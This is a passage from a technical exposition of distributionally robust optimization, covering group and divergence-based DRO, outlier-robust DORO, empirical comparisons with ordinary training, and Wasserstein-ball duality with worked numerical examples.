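Even this difference essentially disappears when the true distribution is known and the model class contains every measurable function. Hu and colleagues prove this for differentiable $f$ and a family of losses that includes the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. Suppose that 70% of patients with certain symptoms have flu and 30% have a cold, so the best prediction is flu. Predicting a cold would be optimal under the adversary's weights only if each cold case had more than 7/3 times the weight of each flu case.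 But a classifier that predicts a cold has larger losses on the flu cases, so the adversary would do better to shift weight towards them. The DRO solution must therefore predict flu too, at least wherever the adversary leaves any weight.

For limited models and finite samples, Hu and colleagues show that any stationary point of DRO training, where the gradient is zero, is also a stationary point of ordinary training with a steeper loss. The gradient of the steeper loss is the original gradient multiplied by a factor that never falls as the loss grows. For a KL ball, this factor is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$, where $\ell$ is the original loss and $\lambda$ is the dual multiplier. For example, the logistic loss is $\log(1+e^{-m})$, where the margin $m$ is positive for a correct prediction and negative for a wrong one. If $\lambda$ is 1, the KL dual amounts to minimizing the average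 of $1+e^{-m}$, which is the exponential loss plus a constant. At a margin of −3, the gradient has size 0.95 for the logistic loss and 20 for the exponential loss. DRO therefore makes the classifier respond much more strongly to its worst mistakes, but there is no general mathematical reason to expect a lower error rate under a shift.

A limited model class leaves some room for improvement. A linear classifier may not be able to classify every region correctly, and a steeper loss changes which errors it makes, which may help under the shift that actually occurs. Regression leaves more room because people usually train and evaluate with the same loss, such as squared error. Minimizing the worst case then limits the loss they care about, although Hu and colleagues warn that the steeper loss can make the result extremely sensitive to outliers.

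### Groups fixed in advance

The ranking theorem also depends on the adversary's freedom to single out exactly the points that a classifier gets wrong. Suppose that a minority makes up 10% of the data and the adversary may change only the proportions of the two groups. With a $\chi^2$ radius of 0.25, two classifiers might compare as follows:

| Classifier | Majority error | Minority error | Overall error | Worst case, any reweighting | Worst case, groups only |
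|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 55% | 10% | 25% | 17.5% |
| B | 12% | 12% | 12% | 28.2% | 12% |

If the adversary can reweight individual points, A looks better than B in the worst case, as it does on average. If the adversary can change only the group proportions, it can hurt A most by raising the minority's share to 25% but cannot hurt B at all, and B then looks better in the worst case.

Hu and colleagues propose an ambiguity set in which the adversary may reweight groups of data but not the points within them. The user chooses the groups, for instance by class, or by the time or place of collection. For a small $\chi^2$ ball of radius $\rho$, the worst-case risk is the ordinary risk plus $\sqrt\rho$ times the standard deviation of risk across groups.

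They tested the idea with linear models on eight datasets, using a KL radius of 0.5. Of the twelve comparisons, eight let the class proportions change and four let the proportions of subcategories within classes change. Unstructured DRO had a higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve, although some of the differences were tiny. The structured version had a lower worst-case error over group proportions than ERM in eleven. On the Adult census data, it reduced that worst-case error from 30.4% to 19.1%, while ordinary error rose from 15.3% to 18.7%. The test favoured the structured method because the same groups were used in training and evaluation.

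Group DRO, which Sagawa and coauthors introduced in 2020, has no radius. *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift* (Kim, Jo and Chae, 2026) defines its ambiguity set as the set of all mixtures of the group distributions. The worst mixture puts all the weight on the group with the highest average loss, so the method minimizes the loss of the worst-off group. It still fits one classifier to all groups, and Jeong, Kahng and Kim consider this restrictive when the groups differ substantially (*Multi-Expert Distributionally Robust Optimization for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*).

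### An equivalent mixture of training data

A developer could change the data instead of the algorithm, for example by including more examples from a neglected group. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, show that for a finite set of groups with differentiable losses, every local minimum of the DRO problem is a stationary point of ordinary training on some mixture of the groups. In their illustration, ERM classifies 97% of a majority and 58% of a minority correctly, while DRO gets 83% and 82%. For convex losses, ordinary training on a suitably weighted data set would give the same result as DRO.

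For neural networks the equivalence is weaker, because the DRO solution is a stationary point of the mixture loss but need not be a minimum, and can even be a maximum. The usual saddle-point algorithms would fail to find a solution of that kind, however. Słowik and Bottou conclude that running such an algorithm is, in practice, not substantially different from training on a well-chosen mixture. DRO is still useful for finding the mixture, since the right weights are hard to guess.

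The result also has a converse. Any local minimum of ordinary training on a mixture of the groups is a local minimum of

$$\min_w\max_k\,\big(C_k(w)-c_k\big),$$

where $C_k$ is the expected loss on group $k$ and $c_k$ is a calibration constant for that group. Plain group DRO sets all the constants equal, which can have bad results if one group is simply harder. Suppose a poor camera took the photographs in one group, so that no model can get its loss below 0.30. One model has a loss of 0.05 on the good photographs and 0.31 on the poor ones, and another has 0.29 and 0.30. Plain DRO chooses the second model, which sacrifices nearly all the accuracy on good photographs for a gain of 0.01 on the others. If each constant is instead the best loss achievable on that group alone, here 0.05 and 0.30, the first model wins easily.

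Słowik and Bottou recommend estimating these best achievable losses before using DRO. If a model trained specifically for one group performs unacceptably on it, no DRO solution with the same model class will do better on that group, and the developer needs better data or a different model.

### Mislabelled and outlying points

The problem with the poor camera recurs on a smaller scale when the adversary can reweight individual observations. A mislabelled photograph has a high loss when the classifier is right about it, so the adversary gives it extra weight. In *DORO*, Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021) argue that this extra weight is a direct cause of the poor and unstable results they got from applying CVaR and $\chi^2$ DRO to real data.

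The researchers' first evidence came from COMPAS, a data set for predicting whether criminal defendants will reoffend. On the 5,049 training examples, both DRO methods were less accurate than ERM, and their accuracy fluctuated during training although the loss fell steadily. The researchers then trained a model with ERM and removed the 200 examples with the highest loss, repeating this until they had removed 1,000. On the remaining data, DRO became accurate and stable. This result alone is weak evidence, since removing the hardest fifth of a data set also removes some examples that are difficult but correct. However, when they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ERM became only slightly worse, while both DRO methods became much worse and unstable again.

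Their remedy, distributional and outlier robust optimization (DORO), assumes that an unknown fraction of the data is contaminated. The user chooses a fraction $\epsilon$ at least as large as the contaminated fraction. In each batch, the algorithm discards the fraction $\epsilon$ of examples with the highest losses and finds the worst-case weights among the rest. In the running example with losses 0, 1, 2 and 5, CVaR at level one half is 3.5. Replacing 5 with 500 raises it to 251. DORO with $\epsilon=0.25$ discards the largest loss and gives 1.67 in both cases.

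Zhai and colleagues compared the methods on COMPAS, on CelebA (celebrity photographs, where the task is to detect blond hair) and on CivilComments (online comments, where the task is to detect toxicity). These are the accuracies on the worst-off group, in percent:

| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 | 53.9 | 64.6 |
| CVaR | 68.2 | 66.4 | 63.9 |
| CVaR with DORO | 69.1 | 72.2 | 68.0 |
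| $\chi^2$ DRO | 67.3 | 67.8 | 65.6 |
| $\chi^2$ DRO with DORO | 69.2 | 68.3 | 67.2 |

DORO improved every worst-group figure, although the gain for $\chi^2$ on CelebA is well within the margin of error. It also made training on CelebA steadier. For CVaR, the standard deviation of average accuracy across epochs fell from 11.5 to 4.0 points. Even plain DRO helped the worst-off group considerably on CelebA, but average accuracy fell from 95.0% under ERM to 82.8% under CVaR.

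These results depend on group labels. The training algorithm did not use them, but the researchers did when selecting the model and hyperparameters. They also tried selection rules that did not use group labels, but none was satisfactory, and they left the problem open.

Discarding high losses can also harm the people DRO is meant to help, since a neglected minority has high losses too. The smallest group in CelebA makes up about 0.8% of the data, so with $\epsilon=0.01$, a value used in several of the experiments, DORO could in principle discard that whole group. The formal guarantee is weak at such settings. Zhai and colleagues bound the worst group's loss by the larger of three times the DORO risk and $3\sigma\sqrt{\epsilon/(1-\epsilon)}/\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is the smallest group's share and $\sigma^2$ bounds the mean squared loss. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\epsilon=0.01$, the second term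 is $3.02\sigma$, only slightly below the $3.16\sigma$ bound that the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality alone gives for any method.

*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination* (2025) also criticizes the algorithm because it has no proof of convergence and its rule for discarding points can fail even at estimating a mean from contaminated data. Geometry-calibrated DRO instead uses the distances between data points to try to distinguish noise from hard cases.

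### Comparisons with ERM under natural shifts

The largest test so far gives little support to divergence DRO as a general defence. *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023; last revised August 2025) compared 45 methods in 90,000 configurations on 172 pairs of training and target distributions from eight tabular data sets. The robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model, such as a neural network or an ensemble of decision trees, and how hyperparameters were selected mattered more than the ambiguity set or its radius.

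Part of the explanation may be the kind of shift that occurs in practice. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, the 2023 conference version of this work by Liu, Wang and colleagues, examined 169 pairs in which accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of them, over half of the loss came from a change in how the outcome depends on the inputs, rather than in the inputs themselves. A divergence ball can include both kinds of change, but its worst case need not resemble the shift that actually happens. Namkoong's slides on the same project, *Toward a inductive modeling language for distribution shifts*, report an experiment in which the team trained decision-tree ensembles directly on the worst-case distribution from KL-DRO. Accuracy in the worst of 50 target states improved, but overall accuracy across the states dropped a lot.

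*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026) reports similar results, including on a regression problem, to which the ranking theorem does not apply. The task was to predict house prices in western California from data on the east. The mean absolute error, in units of 10,000, was 12.66 for both ERM and KL-DRO, 12.68 for $\chi^2$ DRO and 12.99 for CVaR. The paper's own method reached 10.69, so a lower error was possible.

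Kim and colleagues compared classifiers on five tabular data sets in October 2026. They crossed a binary attribute, such as sex, with the label to define four groups, and averaged the following accuracies (in percent) over the data sets:

| Method | Mean over groups | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 72.1 | 44.7 |
| CVaR | 69.1 | 45.6 |
| $\chi^2$ DRO | 70.0 | 47.8 |
| KL-DRO | 69.0 | 43.2 |

The differences from ERM in the last column are small and have no consistent sign. Group structure made a much larger difference. Kim and colleagues took TabPFN, a neural network pretrained to make predictions from tables, and estimated groups by clustering its internal representations of the data within each class. Fine-tuning the same 0.016% of its parameters without any true group labels gave a worst-group accuracy of 47.3% with ERM and 72.6% with group DRO. Some of this gain probably comes from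 balancing the two classes, because both the estimated groups and the evaluation groups depend on the label.

The advantage was smaller on census income data. When the researchers trained in one state and tested in another, group DRO raised average worst-group accuracy from 64.2% to 68.3%, but it lowered worst-group accuracy from 71.9% to 66.4% when they trained in Massachusetts and tested in Michigan.

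Divergence DRO without groups has shown no consistent advantage over ERM under natural shifts, while DRO over well-chosen groups often helps the worst-off group. Theory does not yet establish when either should work. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, observe that existing guarantees mostly concern the original distribution or the worst one in the ambiguity set, rather than the distribution a model will face. In some cases, better data are a more promising remedy. Namkoong gives the example of a model trained in California and used in Puerto Rico, where the relationship between the recorded variables and the outcome differs partly because of language. Adding language to the recorded variables improved the model's performance there.

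## Wasserstein balls and their dual

In a Wasserstein ball, the adversary can move observations to points where no data were observed. With a large enough radius, the worst-case mean in the running example can therefore exceed 5, the largest observation, which no reweighting could achieve. The ball also contains continuous distributions, because each observation's mass can be spread over a small region around it without moving far.

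Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, needed this freedom for models of random processes. An insurer might approximate its reserves by Brownian motion, a continuous random path for which many probabilities have simple formulas. The actual reserves are much less jagged, perhaps rising steadily with premiums and dropping at each claim. The two processes have no density ratio, so every KL ball around the Brownian model excludes the real process, however good the approximation. The Wasserstein distance between them is small if their paths can be paired so that those in each pair stay close together.

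### A single budget for all observations

A transport plan from the empirical distribution amounts to choosing, for each observation $z_i$, a distribution $Q_i$ over the places where its mass will go. The adversary therefore solves

$$\sup_{Q_1,\dots,Q_N}\ \frac1N\sum_i E_{Q_i}[\ell(Z)]\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1N\sum_i E_{Q_i}\big[d(Z,z_i)^p\big]\le\varepsilon^p .$$

The observations share the budget $\varepsilon^p$, and nothing else connects them. (Blanchet and Murthy use the word radius for the budget itself, so with squared costs their radius of 0.25 is $\varepsilon=0.5$ here.)

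Now remove the budget and charge the adversary a price $\lambda\ge0$ per unit of transport cost. Each observation becomes a separate problem, and its value is the highest loss the adversary can reach from $z_i$ after paying for the move:

$$\varphi_\lambda(z_i)=\sup_z\big\{\ell(z)-\lambda\,d(z,z_i)^p\big\}.$$

This is never below $\ell(z_i)$, because staying put is free. Strong duality says that, for $\varepsilon>0$, the right price makes the two problems equivalent:

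$$\sup_{W_p(P,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}E_P[\ell(Z)]\;=\;\min_{\lambda\ge0}\Big\{\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_i\varphi_\lambda(z_i)\Big\}.$$

This dual doesn't need the divergence dual's second multiplier, $\eta$, because each $Q_i$ is already a probability distribution. But it requires a search over all possible outcomes for every observation, which can be hard if the loss comes from a neural network.

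### Every price gives an upper bound

One half of the duality takes only a few lines to prove. Let $P$ be any distribution in the ball, and let $\gamma$ be a cheapest coupling of $Z$, which follows $P$, with $\hat Z$, which follows $\hat P_N$. For any $\lambda\ge0$, subtract the priced transport cost from the loss and add it back:

$$E_P[\ell(Z)]=E_\gamma\big[\ell(Z)-\lambda d(Z,\hat Z)^p\big]+\lambda E_\gamma\big[d(Z,\hat Z)^p\big]\le E_\gamma\big[\varphi_\lambda(\hat Z)\big]+\lambda\varepsilon^p .$$

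The first bracket is at most $\varphi_\lambda(\hat Z)$ by the definition of $\varphi_\lambda$, and the expected transport cost is at most $\varepsilon^p$ because $P$ lies in the ball. Since $\hat Z$ follows the empirical distribution, the resulting bound equals $\lambda\varepsilon^p+\frac1N\sum_i\varphi_\lambda(z_i)$. This bound holds for every $P$ in the ball and every $\lambda\ge 0$, so the worst-case value is at most the minimum of the bound over $\lambda$.

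In the running example, let the loss be $z$, suppose that any real number is a possible outcome, and take $p=1$. If $\lambda<1$, moving mass to the right always raises the loss by more than the penalty, so $\varphi_\lambda$ is infinite. If $\lambda\ge 1$, moving mass brings no net gain, so $\varphi_\lambda(z_i)=z_i$ and the bound is $2+\lambda\varepsilon$. This is smallest at $\lambda=1$, where it equals $2+\varepsilon$. Shifting all four observations to the right by $\varepsilon$ gives a distribution with this mean at Wasserstein distance $\varepsilon$ from the data, so the bound is exact.

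With $p=2$, the best destination is $z_i+1/(2\lambda)$ and $\varphi_\lambda(z_i)=z_i+1/(4\lambda)$. The bound $2+\lambda\varepsilon^2+1/(4\lambda)$ is smallest at $\lambda=1/(2\varepsilon)$, where it is again $2+\varepsilon$. The only worst-case distribution now shifts every observation by $\varepsilon$, whereas with $p=1$ there are many. For example, at $\varepsilon=0.5$ and $p=1$, the adversary does equally well by moving all the mass at 5 to 7 or by moving a thousandth of the total mass 500 units to the right.

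### Why there is no gap

Zhang, Yang and Gao (2022), in *A Simple and General Duality Proof for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, study how the worst-case expected loss changes with the transport budget. Let $V(r)$ be the largest expected loss with a budget of $r=\varepsilon^p$. Suppose that reaching one distribution uses $r_1$ of the budget and reaching another uses $r_2$. An equal mixture of the two requires at most the average of $r_1$ and $r_2$, and its expected loss is exactly the average of their losses. The same reasoning works for other proportions, so $V$ is concave.

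At any $r>0$, a concave function has a line that touches its graph at $r$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. If the slope of this line is $\lambda$, then $V(s)\le V(r)+\lambda(s-r)$ for every budget $s\ge0$, and so

$$V(r)\;\ge\;\lambda r+\sup_{s\ge0}\{V(s)-\lambda s\}.$$

The supremum on the right is the most the adversary can achieve when movement is unlimited but penalized at rate $\lambda$. The observations then have no common constraint, so the adversary can maximize for each of them separately, and the supremum equals $\frac1N\sum_i\varphi_\lambda(z_i)$. The worst case is therefore at least the dual bound at this $\lambda$. By the upper bound, it is also at most the dual bound, so the two are equal. (If $V$ is infinite, the upper bound makes the dual infinite too.) As in the divergence dual, the optimal $\lambda$ is the rate at which the worst-case loss rises with the budget.

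When the nominal distribution is continuous, maximizing separately for each starting point requires the adversary to choose destinations for uncountably many points in a measurable way. Zhang and colleagues call the required condition the interchangeability principle, since it permits swapping the expectation and the supremum. They prove that the dual formula holds at all positive radii if and only if this principle holds at every positive value of the dual multiplier.

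The dual formula can fail at radius zero, for example with a single observation at 0 and a loss that is 0 there and 1 everywhere else. At $\varepsilon=0$ the worst-case expected loss is 0, but the dual gives 1. At any positive radius the worst case is 1, because the probability mass can move slightly away from 0.

If there are finitely many possible outcomes, none of this machinery is necessary. Blanchet, Murthy and Nguyen (2021) point out in *Statistical Analysis of Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Estimators* that the adversary's problem is then a finite linear program whose unknowns are the entries of a transport table, and that the formula is its ordinary dual.

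### Conditions in the published proofs

The main proofs differ in what they assume:

| Source | Transport cost | Loss | Nominal distribution | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn | A norm, with $p=1$ | Maximum of finitely many concave functions | Empirical, on a closed convex set in $\mathbb R^m$ | Conic duality for moment problems |
| Blanchet and Murthy | Lower semicontinuous | Upper semicontinuous | Any, on a complete separable metric space | Approximation by compact sets |
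| Gao and Kleywegt | $d^p$ for any $p\ge1$ | Upper semicontinuous | Any with a finite $p$-th moment, on a complete separable metric space | Explicit construction of nearly worst distributions |
| Zhang and colleagues | Any measurable cost that is zero for staying put | Any measurable function | Any that satisfies the interchangeability principle | Concavity in the budget |

At a jump, an upper semicontinuous loss takes the higher value and a lower semicontinuous cost takes the lower one. Each result also requires the nominal expected loss to be finite, or at least not $-\infty$.

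The assumptions of Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn are the narrowest, but they have the practical benefit of turning the dual into a finite convex program. Blanchet and Murthy worked independently of Gao and Kleywegt, and the two pairs released their papers within days of each other. Blanchet and Murthy remarked that Gao and Kleywegt's proof appeared to assume that closed balls are compact. This is true in $\mathbb R^m$ but false in the spaces of random paths that Blanchet and Murthy needed for the insurance application.

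The interchangeability principle always holds for an empirical distribution, so with a finite data set we can use the dual for any measurable loss, including discontinuous ones such as a classifier's 0-1 loss.

The choice of transport cost controls how the adversary can change the data. Blanchet and colleagues describe a regression problem in which changing the response carries a weight $a$. If $a$ is infinite, the adversary can perturb the predictors but not the response. The transport cost can also be the same for every move, whatever its length. Gao and Kleywegt note that if this cost is 1, the Wasserstein distance of order one becomes total variation. For the standard total variation ball of radius 0.1, with outcomes up to 10, the dual gives the same worst-case mean as before. At $\lambda=10$, moving an observation brings no net gain, and the bound is $10\times0.1+2=3$.

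### Where the mass goes

The proof of the upper bound used two inequalities, and a worst-case distribution must make both of them equalities at the optimal multiplier $\lambda^*$. Blanchet and Murthy conclude that mass from $z_i$ may go only to points that maximize $\ell(z)-\lambda^*d(z,z_i)^p$, and that if $\lambda^*$ is positive, the worst-case distribution lies on the boundary of the ball. If $\lambda^*$ is zero, the radius is large enough for all the mass to move to points where the loss is largest.

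Sometimes an observation has two equally good destinations, and the adversary has to divide its mass between them. Suppose the loss is 1 if $z\ge3$ and 0 otherwise, so the expected loss is the probability that $z\ge3$, which is 0.25 in the data. Let $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$. The adversary first moves the observation at 2, the closest one below the threshold, to 3. This uses $0.25\times1=0.25$ of the radius. Moving all the mass at 1 to 3 would use another $0.25\times2=0.5$, but only 0.25 remains, so the adversary moves half the mass at 1. The worst-case distribution puts 0.25 at 0, 0.125 at 1, 0.375 at 3 and 0.25 at 5, which raises the expected loss to 0.625.

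The optimal price here is $\tfrac12$, at which the mass at 1 gains nothing by moving and loses nothing either. The dual confirms the answer:

$$\tfrac12\cdot0.5+\tfrac14\big(0+0+\tfrac12+1\big)=0.625.$$

Gao and Kleywegt's proof of duality constructs worst cases in much the same way. When $\lambda$ is just above $\tfrac12$, only the observation at 2 moves, and the plan has a transport cost of 0.25. When $\lambda$ is just below $\tfrac12$, the observations at 1 and 2 both move, and the transport cost is 0.75. An equal mixture of the two plans has a transport cost of exactly 0.5. In general, they take near-optimal moves for values of $\lambda$ slightly above and below $\lambda^*$, mix them to use up the budget, and show that the loss of the mixture approaches the dual value.

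They also prove that the adversary never needs to split the mass of more than one observation. Fix two candidate destinations for each observation and let the adversary choose what share of the mass goes to each. This is a linear program with a single budget constraint, so it has an optimal solution in which at most one share is strictly between 0 and 1. Therefore, if a worst-case distribution exists, one exists with at most $N+1$ points. Splitting hardly matters when the data set is large. If the adversary has to move each observation in $K$ equal pieces, the worst-case value falls by an amount of order $1/(NK)$, provided that $\lambda^*$ is above the growth rate defined below and the loss function grows at most linearly.

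Splitting the mass is unnecessary when the loss is concave, the set of outcomes is convex and the transport cost is convex in the destination. Sending all the mass to the average of the two destinations then gives a loss at least as high, with no higher transport cost.

Blanchet and Murthy show that, for a nominal distribution without atoms, the largest probability of a closed set $A$ over the ball equals the nominal probability of an enlarged set. This set contains every point that can be moved to $A$ at a cost of at most $1/\lambda^*$. In the threshold example $1/\lambda^*$ is 2, so the enlarged set would be $z\ge1$. The observation that had to be split lies on the edge of this set, and no split is needed when single points have no mass. Blanchet and Murthy use the result to bound the probability that an insurer's reserves run out, which requires only a calculation under the convenient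 Brownian model.

### When no distribution attains the worst case

Suppose the loss is $\max(z-6,0)$, the amount by which $z$ exceeds 6. No observation is above 6, so the average loss on the data is zero. With $p=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.5$, the adversary can move 0.01 of the mass from 5 to 55, which raises the average loss to $0.01\times49=0.49$. Moving 0.001 of the mass from 5 to 505 raises it to 0.499. Moving less mass farther brings the average loss arbitrarily close to 0.5, but no distribution in the ball reaches it. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give the same construction with a single observation at 0 and the loss $\max(z-1,0)$.

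No worst-case distribution exists here because the optimality conditions cannot all hold. The optimal dual multiplier is 1, and at that value the inner maximum for each observation is attained only at the observation itself, so a worst-case distribution would have to leave all the mass in place. But because the multiplier is positive, the distribution would also have to lie at the full radius from the empirical distribution, which requires moving mass. Critics of Wasserstein balls often cite such sequences of tiny, distant masses as unrealistic.

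Gao and Kleywegt give a precise criterion in terms of the growth rate of the loss,

$$\kappa=\limsup_{d(z,z_0)\to\infty}\frac{\ell(z)-\ell(z_0)}{d(z,z_0)^p},$$

where $z_0$ is any fixed point. At a price below $\kappa$, the adversary gains without limit by moving farther, so $\lambda^*$ is never below $\kappa$. If $\lambda^*>\kappa$ and the outcomes range over $\mathbb R^m$, a worst-case distribution exists. If $\lambda^*=\kappa$, it depends on whether the maximizers of the inner problems are far enough away to use up the budget. Both the loss $z$ and the loss $\max(z-6,0)$ have $\lambda^*=\kappa=1$ when $p=1$. For the loss $z$, every point to the right of an observation is a maximizer, so the adversary can spend exactly the right amount. For $\max(z-6,0)$, the only maximizer is the observation itself.

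With $p=2$, the growth rate of $\max(z-6,0)$ relative to squared distance is zero, and the worst case is attained. The optimal dual multiplier is $\tfrac14$, and the adversary moves a quarter of the mass at 5 to the point 7. The worst-case loss is then 0.0625, an eighth of its value under $p=1$ at the same radius.

Under Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn's assumptions, a worst-case distribution exists if the set of possible outcomes is bounded or the loss is concave. A worst-case distribution can also fail to exist when the loss is not upper semicontinuous, but this problem is less serious. If the threshold loss is 1 only for $z$ strictly above 3, moving mass to 3 itself does not increase the loss. The adversary has to move it slightly farther, so distributions in the ball can approach the worst-case probability of 0.625 but none attains it.

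### Choosing the order of the distance

With a loss of $z^2$ and $p=1$, the worst case is infinite at every positive radius. Moving a mass of $\varepsilon/D$ from 5 to $5+D$ uses the whole budget and raises the expected loss by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{D}\big((5+D)^2-25\big)=\varepsilon(10+D),$$

which has no upper limit as $D$ grows. In the dual, $z^2-\lambda|z-z_i|$ is unbounded whatever the price. Blanchet and Murthy show that this happens whenever the loss grows faster than the transport cost from a set of starting points with positive probability. A DRO problem with such a loss is useless for choosing a decision, because every decision with the same kind of growth has the same infinite worst case.

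Limiting the possible outcomes makes the worst-case expected loss finite but very sensitive to the limit. If outcomes lie between 0 and 10, the worst case at $\varepsilon=0.5$ moves 0.1 of the mass from 5 to 10, which raises the expected loss from 7.5 to 15. If outcomes can go up to 1000, the worst-case expected loss at the same radius is 510.

Squared transport costs solve the problem, since they grow as fast as the loss. For $\lambda>1$, the inner problem has its maximum at $z=\lambda z_i/(\lambda-1)$, and its value is $\lambda z_i^2/(\lambda-1)$. The observations have a mean square of 7.5, so the dual is

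$$\min_{\lambda>1}\left\{\lambda\varepsilon^2+7.5\,\frac{\lambda}{\lambda-1}\right\}=\big(\sqrt{7.5}+\varepsilon\big)^2,$$

with the minimum at $\lambda=1+\sqrt{7.5}/\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=0.5$ the worst-case loss is about 10.49. The adversary multiplies every observation by about 1.183, so the observations 0, 1, 2 and 5 move to 0, 1.18, 2.37 and 5.91. The average squared distance is 0.25, exactly the budget. Blanchet and colleagues report a formula of the same form for the variance of a portfolio's return, in which the radius, multiplied by a norm of the portfolio weights, adds to the standard deviation before squaring.

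Gao and Kleywegt recommend an order $p$ high enough to keep the growth rate finite. Their theory does not determine which of these orders to use, and the modeller's choice can change the answer considerably. At the same radius, a higher order gives a smaller ball because it penalizes long moves relatively more.

### A separate budget for every observation

As $p$ tends to infinity, the longest move determines the entire cost. The distance $W_\infty$ between two distributions is the smallest number $\varepsilon$ such that some transport plan moves no mass farther than $\varepsilon$, or the limit of such numbers if no plan is best. The adversary can no longer save on one observation in order to spend more on another. With a finite data set in $\mathbb R^m$, the worst case is therefore

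$$\sup_{W_\infty(P,\hat P_N)\le\varepsilon}E_P[\ell(Z)]=\frac1N\sum_i\ \sup_{d(z,z_i)\le\varepsilon}\ell(z).$$

This formula has no multiplier to optimize. The left side is at most the right side because mass that starts at $z_i$ ends within $\varepsilon$ of it. The two sides are equal because the adversary can move every observation to the worst point within that distance, or to a point whose value is arbitrarily close to the supremum if no point attains it.

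Minimizing the right side over a model's parameters is ordinary adversarial training, for which Kuhn and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy. In image classification, $z_i$ is a photograph with its label, and $d$ measures the change in the pixels but is infinite if the label changes. For each photograph, the developer looks for the perturbation of size at most $\varepsilon$ that most increases the loss, then trains the model on the perturbed photographs.

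The concavity argument does not work for $W_\infty$, because the transport cost of a mixture of two distributions can equal the larger of their two costs. Zhang and colleagues therefore prove the formula separately for this case, for general nominal distributions on a complete separable metric space with a continuous transport cost. They also give a counterexample with a discontinuous cost. The worst-case value can also jump as the radius grows. In the threshold example, the worst-case probability of reaching 3 stays at 0.25 for every radius below 1 and rises to 0.5 at radius 1, when the observation at 2 can be moved to 3.

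The following worst-case losses are for the four observations at $\varepsilon=0.5$, with any real outcome possible:

| Loss | Average on the data | $p=1$ | $p=2$ | $p=\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z$ | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| $z^2$ | 7.5 | infinite | 10.49 | 9.75 |
| $\max(z-6,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 (not attained) | 0.0625 | 0 |
| 1 if $z\ge3$, otherwise 0 | 0.25 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The values never increase from left to right, because each ball contains the next one. For the loss $z^2$, the adversary with squared costs moves the observation at 5 by 0.91 and leaves the one at 0 unchanged. Under $W_\infty$, the adversary moves both by 0.5. A model trained adversarially at radius $\varepsilon$ is therefore protected against every input changing by up to $\varepsilon$ at once, but not against a few inputs changing by more.

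## When the Wasserstein problem can be solved

Evaluating the Wasserstein dual at a multiplier $\lambda$ requires computing $\varphi_\lambda(z_i)$ for every observation $z_i$. This is the maximum, over all points to which the adversary could move $z_i$, of the loss minus $\lambda$ times the transport cost. A search that stops at a local maximum that is not global underestimates $\varphi_\lambda$, so the resulting dual value may be lower than the true worst case and is not a guaranteed upper bound. For one-dimensional outcomes, searching a fine grid of candidate points is enough, but in 20 dimensions a grid with ten points per coordinate has $10^{20}$ points.

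*Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Gao and Xie, 2021) lists the few cases that don't require such a search. Either the set of possible outcomes is small and finite, or the loss is a maximum of a few concave functions, depends on the data through a linear model, or curves less sharply than the transport cost.

### Maxima of concave functions

Suppose $\ell(z)=\max_k\ell_k(z)$, where each of the $K$ pieces is concave, and the transport cost is a norm with $p=1$. The adversary can then solve $K$ problems for each observation, one per piece, and keep the largest value. Each problem maximizes a concave function minus a convex cost, so every local maximum is global. When the possible outcomes form a closed convex set, Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn combine these problems and the choice of $\lambda$ into one finite convex program.

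For a piecewise linear loss with pieces $a_k\cdot z+b_k$ and outcomes limited by linear inequalities $Cz\le g$, the program is

$$\begin{aligned}\min_{\lambda,\,s,\,\gamma\ge0}\quad&\lambda\varepsilon+\frac1N\sum_i s_i\\ \text{subject to}\quad& a_k\cdot z_i+b_k+\gamma_{ik}\cdot(g-Cz_i)\le s_i,\\ &\|a_k-C^{\top}\gamma_{ik}\|_*\le\lambda\qquad\text{for all } i \text{ and } k.\end{aligned}$$

At the optimum, $s_i$ equals $\varphi_\lambda(z_i)$. The dual norm $\|a\|_*$ is the largest value of $a\cdot u$ over all $u$ with $\|u\|\le1$, which is the most that $a\cdot z$ can rise per unit of distance. The vectors $\gamma_{ik}$ are Lagrange multipliers for the constraints on the outcomes. If the outcomes are unconstrained, these vectors disappear, $\lambda$ must be at least the steepest slope, $\max_k\|a_k\|_*$, and the worst-case expected loss is the average loss on the data plus $\varepsilon\max_k\|a_k\|_*$.

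Take the loss $\max(z-6,0)$ at $\varepsilon=0.5$. With unlimited outcomes, its worst-case value was 0.5 and no distribution attained it. If outcomes cannot exceed 10, the program reduces to

$$\min_{0\le\lambda\le1}\Big\{0.5\lambda+\tfrac14\sum_i\max\big(4-\lambda(10-z_i),\,0\big)\Big\}.$$

The minimum is 0.4, at $\lambda=0.8$. The adversary attains it by moving 0.1 of the mass from 5 to 10, where the loss is 4.

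If the slopes $a_k$ and intercepts $b_k$ depend linearly on the decision, the same program can also optimize the decision. With the 1-norm or the $\infty$-norm as transport cost, the program is linear and standard software can solve it. It can still be too large to solve easily, because it repeats the constraints $NK$ times. Written directly, the sum of the absolute values of $m$ coordinates has $2^m$ linear pieces, although Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn treat such sums separately. They also derive similar linear programs for the probability that a system leaves a safe region with flat sides, and for losses that are the optimal value of a later linear program. If some pieces are not concave, a program of the same form still gives an upper bound.

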